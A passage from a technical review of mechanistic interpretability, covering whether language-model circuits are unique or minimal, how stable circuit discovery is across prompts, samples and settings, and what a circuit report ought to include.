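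Researchers can report components separately instead of merging them all into one circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the circuits that fit the evidence equally well instead of picking one arbitrarily. For dormant backups, a researcher could list the components that are normally active, then list the backups separately along with the ablation that activates them. This keeps the main circuit small, and anyone who plans to ablate the name movers can still see that the model will probably keep working.

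## Whether a behavior has one minimal set

If two parts of a model can do the same job, it is unclear whether researchers should speak of "the" minimal circuit, meaning a faithful circuit with no faithful proper subset. At least one minimal circuit always exists. The full model is faithful to itself, and it has finitely many components, so at least one faithful circuit has the fewest components. Such a smallest circuit is also minimal, because any faithful proper subset would have fewer components.

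This argument doesn't guarantee a small circuit. If a model adds up the outputs of 100 components and the answer depends on every one, the only faithful circuit is the full model. When Hadad and colleagues required guarantees over a wide region of inputs, their digit classifier kept 28.8 of its 31 neurons, which is close to this case.

A behavior can also have several minimal circuits. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its mirrored disks fail, or if either disk and the CPU fail. The minimal sets of faults are {power}, {disk 1, disk 2}, {disk 1, CPU} and {disk 2, CPU}. The smallest set, {power}, is unique, but an engineer who knew only about the power supply would miss the other three ways the server can fail.

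### The common core

Even if a behavior has many minimal circuits, they might all share some components. The *common core* is the set of components that belong to every faithful circuit. If the core is faithful by itself, it is the only subset-minimal circuit; otherwise, there are at least two.

If faithfulness is monotonic, finding the core takes only one test per component. A component belongs to the core exactly when removing it alone breaks the full model, meaning that it is a blocking set by itself.

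The core can be empty. No fault appears in all four of the server's minimal sets, and in the A-OR-B model from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, {A} and {B} are both smallest circuits but share no component. The one-test method also fails when components can cancel each other out. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, removing v₁ from the full network gives the wrong output, yet {v₂, v₄} is faithful and does not include v₁.

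### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

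They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If activations above 0.2 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate, but if the cutoff is 0.6, it is an AND gate. The number of possible interpretations multiplies across neurons, and the 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

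The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

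These counts overstate the problem for someone looking for a minimal circuit, because they include every perfect circuit, even those that contain a smaller one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a component that contributes nothing leaves a circuit faithful, so circuits are never unique without a minimality requirement. Many of the interpretations also describe the same activations with different cutoffs.

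A causal test did not produce a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted only if overwriting the neurons changed the output exactly as changing the step would. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. They also report that sparsity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different one.

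### Circuits trained to avoid each other

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, the mask-training method whose circuits have to work with everything else set to zero, and searched over edges only. After finding one circuit R, they trained another with an extra penalty:

λ · (1/|E|) · Σ P(e is kept), summed over the edges e in R,

where E is the set of all edges. Reusing an edge from R now costs more than using a new one, so training avoids R's edges unless they help enough to justify the price.

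On IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were both right on 100% of prompts. They shared 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. Without the penalty, two circuits from different random seeds had an IoU of 18.5%. On eight other tests, covering grammar and Docstring, the penalty gave pairs with IoUs between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was right more than 91% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the IOI search until they had 20 circuits, which averaged about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, although accuracy on IOI there was only about 80%.

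They conclude that a task has many valid mechanisms and that researchers should stop treating a discovered circuit as the only mechanism. They argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation.

The two IOI circuits, A and B, are less independent than their 4.1% overlap suggests. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so if the circuits were separate routes to the answer, the model should still do the task. With A removed, it was right only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or other edges outside A interfere with it. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

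The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits are also more important than their number suggests. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. Training kept these 11 even though the penalty discouraged reusing them, and a circuit of only these edges gave the right answer on more than 90% of prompts. Two circuits that both contained these 11 edges, with the other 917 or so chosen at random, would have an IoU of about 2%, even though the edges most responsible for their accuracy would be identical.

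A low IoU is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms when the circuits contain unnecessary edges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra edges may be noise. Pruning each circuit until it is subset-minimal and then comparing what is left would be more informative. Counting shared nodes doesn't show whether the mechanisms differ, because each IOI circuit uses around 70% of the nodes, and random selections of the same sizes would have an overlap of about 54%. The measured node overlap was 64%.

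### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges exhaustively for the most compact circuit that still worked. They found a chain of three edges:

input → first MLP layer → head 7 in layer 10 → output

The middle edge supplies only the head's value. With everything else set to zero, this chain was right on 86.7% of IOI prompts.

The chain probably does not work the way the full model does. No edge supplies the head's queries or keys, so its keys are the same at every position and it attends equally to all tokens. It therefore reads the repeated name twice and the other name once. Wang and colleagues found that in the full model this head makes the correct answer less likely, because it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. If it also lowers them in the chain, it lowers the repeated name's logit more, which favors the correct answer.

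The table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues removed these edges from the full model and left everything else intact.

| Edges removed | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model needs at least two of the three edges, but no single edge is necessary. With fewer than two, it does worse than guessing, which means it tends to favor the repeated name.

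With the edge from the head to the output removed, accuracy is 99.8%, but removing the head's value input as well lowers it to 31.6%. This drop is hard to explain, because without the edge to the output, the head can affect the answer only through the few components that come after it. The result needs to be replicated before it can support conclusions about how the model does the task.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether other circuits could work without the chain. Deleting its three edges from the circuits they had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When they banned the three edges from the start, their search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. So far, the chain looks like a core the task requires, at least for circuits that DiscoGP can find.

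They then split IOI by the order of the names. In one half, the sentences begin like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave", and in the other, like "John and Mary went to the store, John gave". For each half, the search found accurate circuits that used under 3.5% of the edges and none of the three banned edges. They take this as evidence that even the three-edge core is dispensable.

But splitting the task makes it easier, because the right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit can then succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Alternatives that work on only half of the task therefore don't show that the full task has no core.

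### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the logit difference. The first and last edges together add 5, and so do the middle two. These two pairs have the same effect and no edge in common. With thousands of edges, such coincidences should be plentiful. The general argument has four steps:

1. Assume that a circuit's effect on the model's outputs is approximately the sum of its edges' separate effects. For N prompts with m logits each, the effect is a list of D = N · m numbers.
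2. Round each number to a multiple of δ. If no edge changes any number by more than B, circuits with s edges can produce at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ different rounded lists.
3. Count the circuits with s edges. If there are more circuits than lists, two circuits must have the same list, so their summed effects differ by at most δ. If there are enough more, two circuits with the same list must also have a low overlap.
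4. Suppose each circuit's logits stay within half of the full model's smallest margin between its top two answers. Both circuits then give the same answers as the full model.

The gap is between steps 3 and 4. Counting shows that two circuits match each other, but they might match because both fail in the same way. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. Its formal statement also assumes that two matching edge sets with low overlap exist. The theorem therefore explains how alternative circuits could arise, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has them for IOI.

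The counting condition can also be hard to meet. The proof treats each head and each MLP layer as a single edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets. With 100 prompts and one number per prompt, rounded to one of only three values, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible lists, which is more than the number of subsets. Counting all 32,491 edges separately would allow many more prompts, but the sum in step 1 is an approximation around the full model and may be inaccurate for a circuit that sets 97% of the edges to zero.

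*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites more direct evidence that models can have several mechanisms for one task. In the earlier work it cites, models ran more than one algorithm for the task in parallel.

### How strict the test is

Chen and colleagues measure accuracy in their main results, so a circuit passes even if it scores the right name only slightly higher than the alternatives. More circuits can pass a loose test like this than a stricter one.

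They provide a way to estimate how much this matters. They ran Edge Pruning with several random seeds, using either a loss that rewards only the right answer or its usual loss, the KL divergence from the full model's output distribution. Neither version penalized overlap.

| Task | Training loss | Lowest IoU between two runs | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
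| IOI | Right answer only | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | Right answer only | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 88.3% |

Matching the whole distribution made the lowest IoU about five times as high on IOI and three times as high on Docstring. Chen and colleagues suggest that this stability is only apparent, because KL divergence makes the search keep edges that preserve the output in general but have little to do with the task. That is plausible for some edges, but someone who wants to explain the model's whole output, not just its choice between two names, has good reason to keep them. For that purpose, much of the disagreement between circuits comes from the loose test.

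The circuits still differ under the stricter loss. An IoU of 0.34 means that two circuits share only about a third of their combined edges. Lower values may be possible, because the way Edge Pruning controls circuit size prevented Chen and colleagues from adding their overlap penalty directly.

Tsui and colleagues applied a strict test from the start of their search for families of circuits. They studied Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 attention heads and MLP layers in total, on subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They replaced the activation of each component outside a circuit with its activation on another prompt from the same subject. A circuit passed if its KL divergence from the full model was less than 20% of the divergence produced by replacing every component.

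The method trains a program to propose circuits in batches. A successful proposal gets no reward if another successful proposal in the batch is identical to it or a subset of it. This encourages the program to remove unnecessary components and to find alternative circuits. Unlike a penalty on overlap, this rule doesn't reward making circuits as different as possible. If only one minimal circuit exists, the best result is to find it.

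They counted only circuits that fail when any single component is removed. The table shows the results for three subjects.

| Subject | Circuits found | Median size | Components used by any circuit | Components used by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| Second | 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

This is the best evidence here that a language model can have several minimal circuits for one behavior. The circuits are locally minimal, so their differences can't come from components that could be removed individually, though a group of components might still be removable together. For every subject, the circuits found also shared a core, which was 13% to 22% the size of the median circuit. Finding more circuits could shrink these cores but not enlarge them.

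### When the smallest set is unique

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, report a case where the smallest set appears to be unique. They ran the model on pairs of IOI prompts with different answers. At the last token, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from the other prompt and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. They counted a set as sufficient if the model switched on more than 90% of 2,048 pairs.

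One search covered GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seeds. In each model, it tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, as well as every single head and every pair among all 144 heads. GPT-2 small needed three heads. In each of the other five, two heads were enough, and exactly one of the 10,296 pairs worked.

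The result uses the weaker sense of sufficiency, in which a set only has to carry the answer at one point in the computation, so the set can leave out the heads that identify the repeated name. A unique smallest pair also doesn't rule out a larger minimal set that avoids the pair. The server, for example, has one smallest set of faults but four minimal ones.

The size of the smallest set also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 95% instead of 90%, the smallest set had two heads in some of the five models and three in others. In one model, it grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training, although the model's accuracy on the task hardly changed.

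Researchers can establish the size of the smallest set without knowing how many sets of that size there are. He and colleagues tried to find this size for up to three tasks in each of seven other language models, the largest with 7.6 billion parameters. They needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to show that some set of a given size was sufficient, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out every pair of heads. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the resulting upper and lower bounds matched, which established the exact size.

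### Small groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz's second study tested whether different parts of one group of neurons could have the same effect. It used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a question about the first step alone. This made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar".

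Yavuz ran the experiment on 10 or 11 questions in each of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. For each case, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. The smallest subsets that flipped the answer had one to eight neurons.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This was much more common when the model's margin between the right answer and the intermediate one was small. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin.

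Simple arithmetic may explain much of this difference. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the group contains four sufficient sets that don't overlap. If the margin is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The measured effects were uneven but roughly additive. A low margin can therefore allow several separate sufficient sets even if the neurons don't form separate mechanisms.

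Yavuz describes the split by margin as exploratory because the cutoff of 4 was chosen after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B. The low-margin and high-margin cases also use different questions, which may differ in ways other than margin. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from logits and did not check that each one changes the text the model generates. The four subsets that Yavuz did check, for the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, all contained the same two neurons.

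These subsets are sufficient to change an answer, which is a different requirement from preserving a behavior while everything else is ablated. They are minimal only among the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, so neurons outside that group might still provide a separate alternative in the nine high-margin cases where none was found.

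## How results change with prompts, samples and analysis choices

Chen and colleagues penalized overlap to find different circuits for one task, but circuits also differ without that penalty. A low IoU alone doesn't explain why the circuits differ, but a researcher can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
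| Noise | Repeat the search on new samples of the same kind of prompt | The circuits differ, but less so with larger samples |
| Mixed prompts | Search each kind of prompt separately and test each circuit on the other kinds | Each circuit works on its own kind and fails on others |
| Different settings | Change one setting and keep the prompts fixed | The circuit changes with the setting but not when the search is repeated |
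| Several mechanisms for the same prompts | Remove one circuit from the model and test another | The second circuit still works, and larger samples don't remove the difference |

### Noise in the scores

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Patching an edge has a different effect on each prompt. A search averages these effects and keeps the edges with the highest averages, so small errors in the averages can change which edges it keeps.

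Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.11 and 0.10, and each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 25 prompts, the weaker edge has the larger measured average effect about 24% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.10, this rises to 36%. With 2,500 prompts, it almost never happens at either standard deviation.

Variation of this size is realistic. When Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to measure the effects of edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

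They then tested whether EAP-IG returns the same circuit when the prompts change. They used the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled each dataset 100 times by drawing prompts from it at random, allowing repeats.

| Change to the prompts | Average IoU between circuits | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
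| Resample the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate new datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Resampling should change the averages about as much as generating the same number of new prompts, so the lower IoU may reflect some other difference between the tests. The last row does not include the agreement task.

Changing the settings had larger effects. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the reference circuit had 28 edges. Switching from mean ablation to counterfactual values gave a circuit of 16 edges, and also ranking edges by their median effect instead of the sum gave one of 10. The reported sizes and IoUs imply that all 16 edges were among the original 28, but only three of the 10 were. Yet all three circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts.

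The lowest IoU on IOI, 0.071, is less informative. It comes from two circuits, of six and nine edges, that share one edge. Both circuits' outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so they are not competing explanations of the behavior. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with the existence of several valid circuits but does not prove it.

### Rare and common words

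*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a circuit changes when the prompts contain rarer words but require the same computation. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model has to repeat the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training text, and matched the bands for word length. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times per band and three times on a frequency-weighted mixture.

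| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an IoU of 0.37, and circuits from the same band had an IoU of 0.39. Most of the difference between circuits therefore comes from repeating the search, rather than from separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Word frequency had a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC kept, and almost none on where the circuits worked. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

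The averages don't show one exception, in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of common-word prompts, while circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 71.7% of rare-word prompts. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. This is plausible, but it means the smaller circuits omit something that helps with rare words.

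A transfer test is useful only if it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant "copy from the prompt", and another meant "use a memorized table". Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.21, and their accuracy fell from 99.9% to 57.7% when the researchers tested them on the other rule.

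This control makes the main result convincing for copying. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Neither experiment rules out differences at particular token positions or between features inside a component.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

The opposite error is also possible, because one circuit can combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this with addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An entity-binding prompt lists objects in boxes and ends with a question about what one box contains. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the model's edges.

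| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts is highly faithful on both tasks, but 98% of its edges also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits. It is largely a combination of those two circuits, which can't be inferred from its faithfulness alone.

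The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one circuit did in 86, and neither did in seven.

The 86 one-way cases are weak evidence of different mechanisms. In one example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two didn't work for three, so the longer sums may just need extra components. The researchers set their margin for failure by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't account for noise in the search. But some failures are too large to dismiss as noise. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the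 question was about the eighth object.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found a similar split in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand and compared how the edge scores ranked across types. Grouping types with a rank correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, such as problems where the first number is longer. Moving the longer number from first to second sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The number of families depends on the cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.4 gives only one.

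The proposed remedy for mixed prompts is to group them before searching:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets.
4. Search for a circuit in each group.

This method reliably separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, it produced circuits with clearly different coverage in four and a weaker difference in a fifth, while random grouping showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of variants to look for within a task, which is normally unknown. The groups are therefore hypotheses to check with transfer tests.

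### Thousands of defensible settings

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document each system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions based on circuits. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on IOI in GPT-2 small, varying the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt format and sample. Fewer than half (7,561) produced a circuit that met the threshold.

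The median pair of circuits had an IoU of 4%, but this figure depends heavily on the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit can't have an IoU above 0.1% with a 10,000-edge one. By Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so the IoU of those pairs could not have exceeded 4%.

Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether early, middle or late layers dominated. These statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced this to 59.4%, the largest reduction from any single setting, while fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference. When the circuits were equal in size and the statements covered only layers, 27.1% of pairs still differed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the searches find some consistent information, but an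 analyst's choices can still change the conclusion.

The paper presents its next result as a reply to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. If the circuits all implemented the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Circuits with the same accuracies would match this way on about 59.7% of prompts by chance, so κ is only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

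That conclusion is correct for this collection, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for IOI. At the smallest sizes, accuracy was about 51%, roughly what random guessing between two names would give. Two circuits that give random answers will have a κ near zero whatever they contain. More than half of the collection also passed based on comprehensiveness, a metric that normally measures the damage from removing a circuit, not whether the circuit works alone.

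At the largest sizes, accuracy reached about 95% and agreement 92%, similar to the 78–93% agreement in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for models above 70M. Mahale's κ stayed below 0.05 even at these sizes, so the circuits rarely failed on the same prompts, but they had few failures to compare. The two papers are compatible because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a single procedure and circuits that mostly did the task, while Mahale varied the procedure and included many circuits that did not. Running transfer tests on only Mahale's accurate circuits would allow a more direct comparison.

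### Stable circuits that are not specific

A circuit can also be stable because its components matter for almost everything. As described earlier, Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. They also tested neuron circuits and measured how much both kinds varied between prompts. For each kind, they took the top 10% of units on each prompt and defined the task circuit as the units selected on at least half of the prompts. *Reuse* is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. The *specificity gap* is the extra accuracy lost when they ablated a task's own circuit instead of another task's.

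| Units | Search method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task but shared few neurons from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

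Whole MLP layers explain much of the overlap between circuits for different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. The search method affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise IoU of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an IoU of 0.23.

### Averaging over paraphrases

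*Beyond Patching* proposes a search that doesn't need corrupted prompts, so their design can't affect the ranking. It works with gradients with respect to the model's weights:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts and average the gradients over the paraphrases.
2. In each layer, treat the heads and the MLP separately, and find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these averaged gradients.
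3. Score each unit by its share of those directions, multiplied by how well the gradients from different prompts agree.

The method is meant to cancel most effects of wording while keeping the effects of the task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, all ten of its top-ranked heads belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, as did all ten of EAP-IG's. Across twelve tasks, its rankings were about as good as those from EAP methods. It also identified nine heads in the first three layers that helped with every task, which could let researchers separate general components from task-specific ones.

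However, these experiments test the quality of the rankings. They don't test whether separate sets of paraphrases lead to the same circuit, as stability across prompts requires. If two phrasings trigger different mechanisms, averaging will also blend them, which could hide a real difference.

### What to report with a circuit

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average IoU over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own average of 0.56 would fail. But IoU should not be the only criterion, since the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B would also fail even though they transferred well between samples. The findings above suggest that a careful report should include:

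- the prompt templates, the corrupted prompts and the circuit's results on each variant of the task
- the search method, ablation, score and cutoff, and whether the final test ablated every edge outside the circuit (in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, leaving the selected components' other outgoing edges intact raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points)
- the size of each circuit, the overlap between repeated searches and the edges that most searches found
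- how often the circuit and the full model give the same answer on individual prompts
- the damage to unrelated tasks when the circuit is ablated
- every combination of settings tried, including those that produced no circuit, and the share that supports the stated conclusion

For the last item, Mahale suggests accepting a claim only if a preset share of the combinations support it. The lowest share Mahale considered was 80%, but only 41.1% of the combinations supported the most common claim about IOI.

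One hundred repetitions are practical for gradient methods but not for ACDC on larger models. Extracting circuits for *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours with only three searches per condition. Keeping the edges that at least two of the three searches selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so even a few repetitions are useful.
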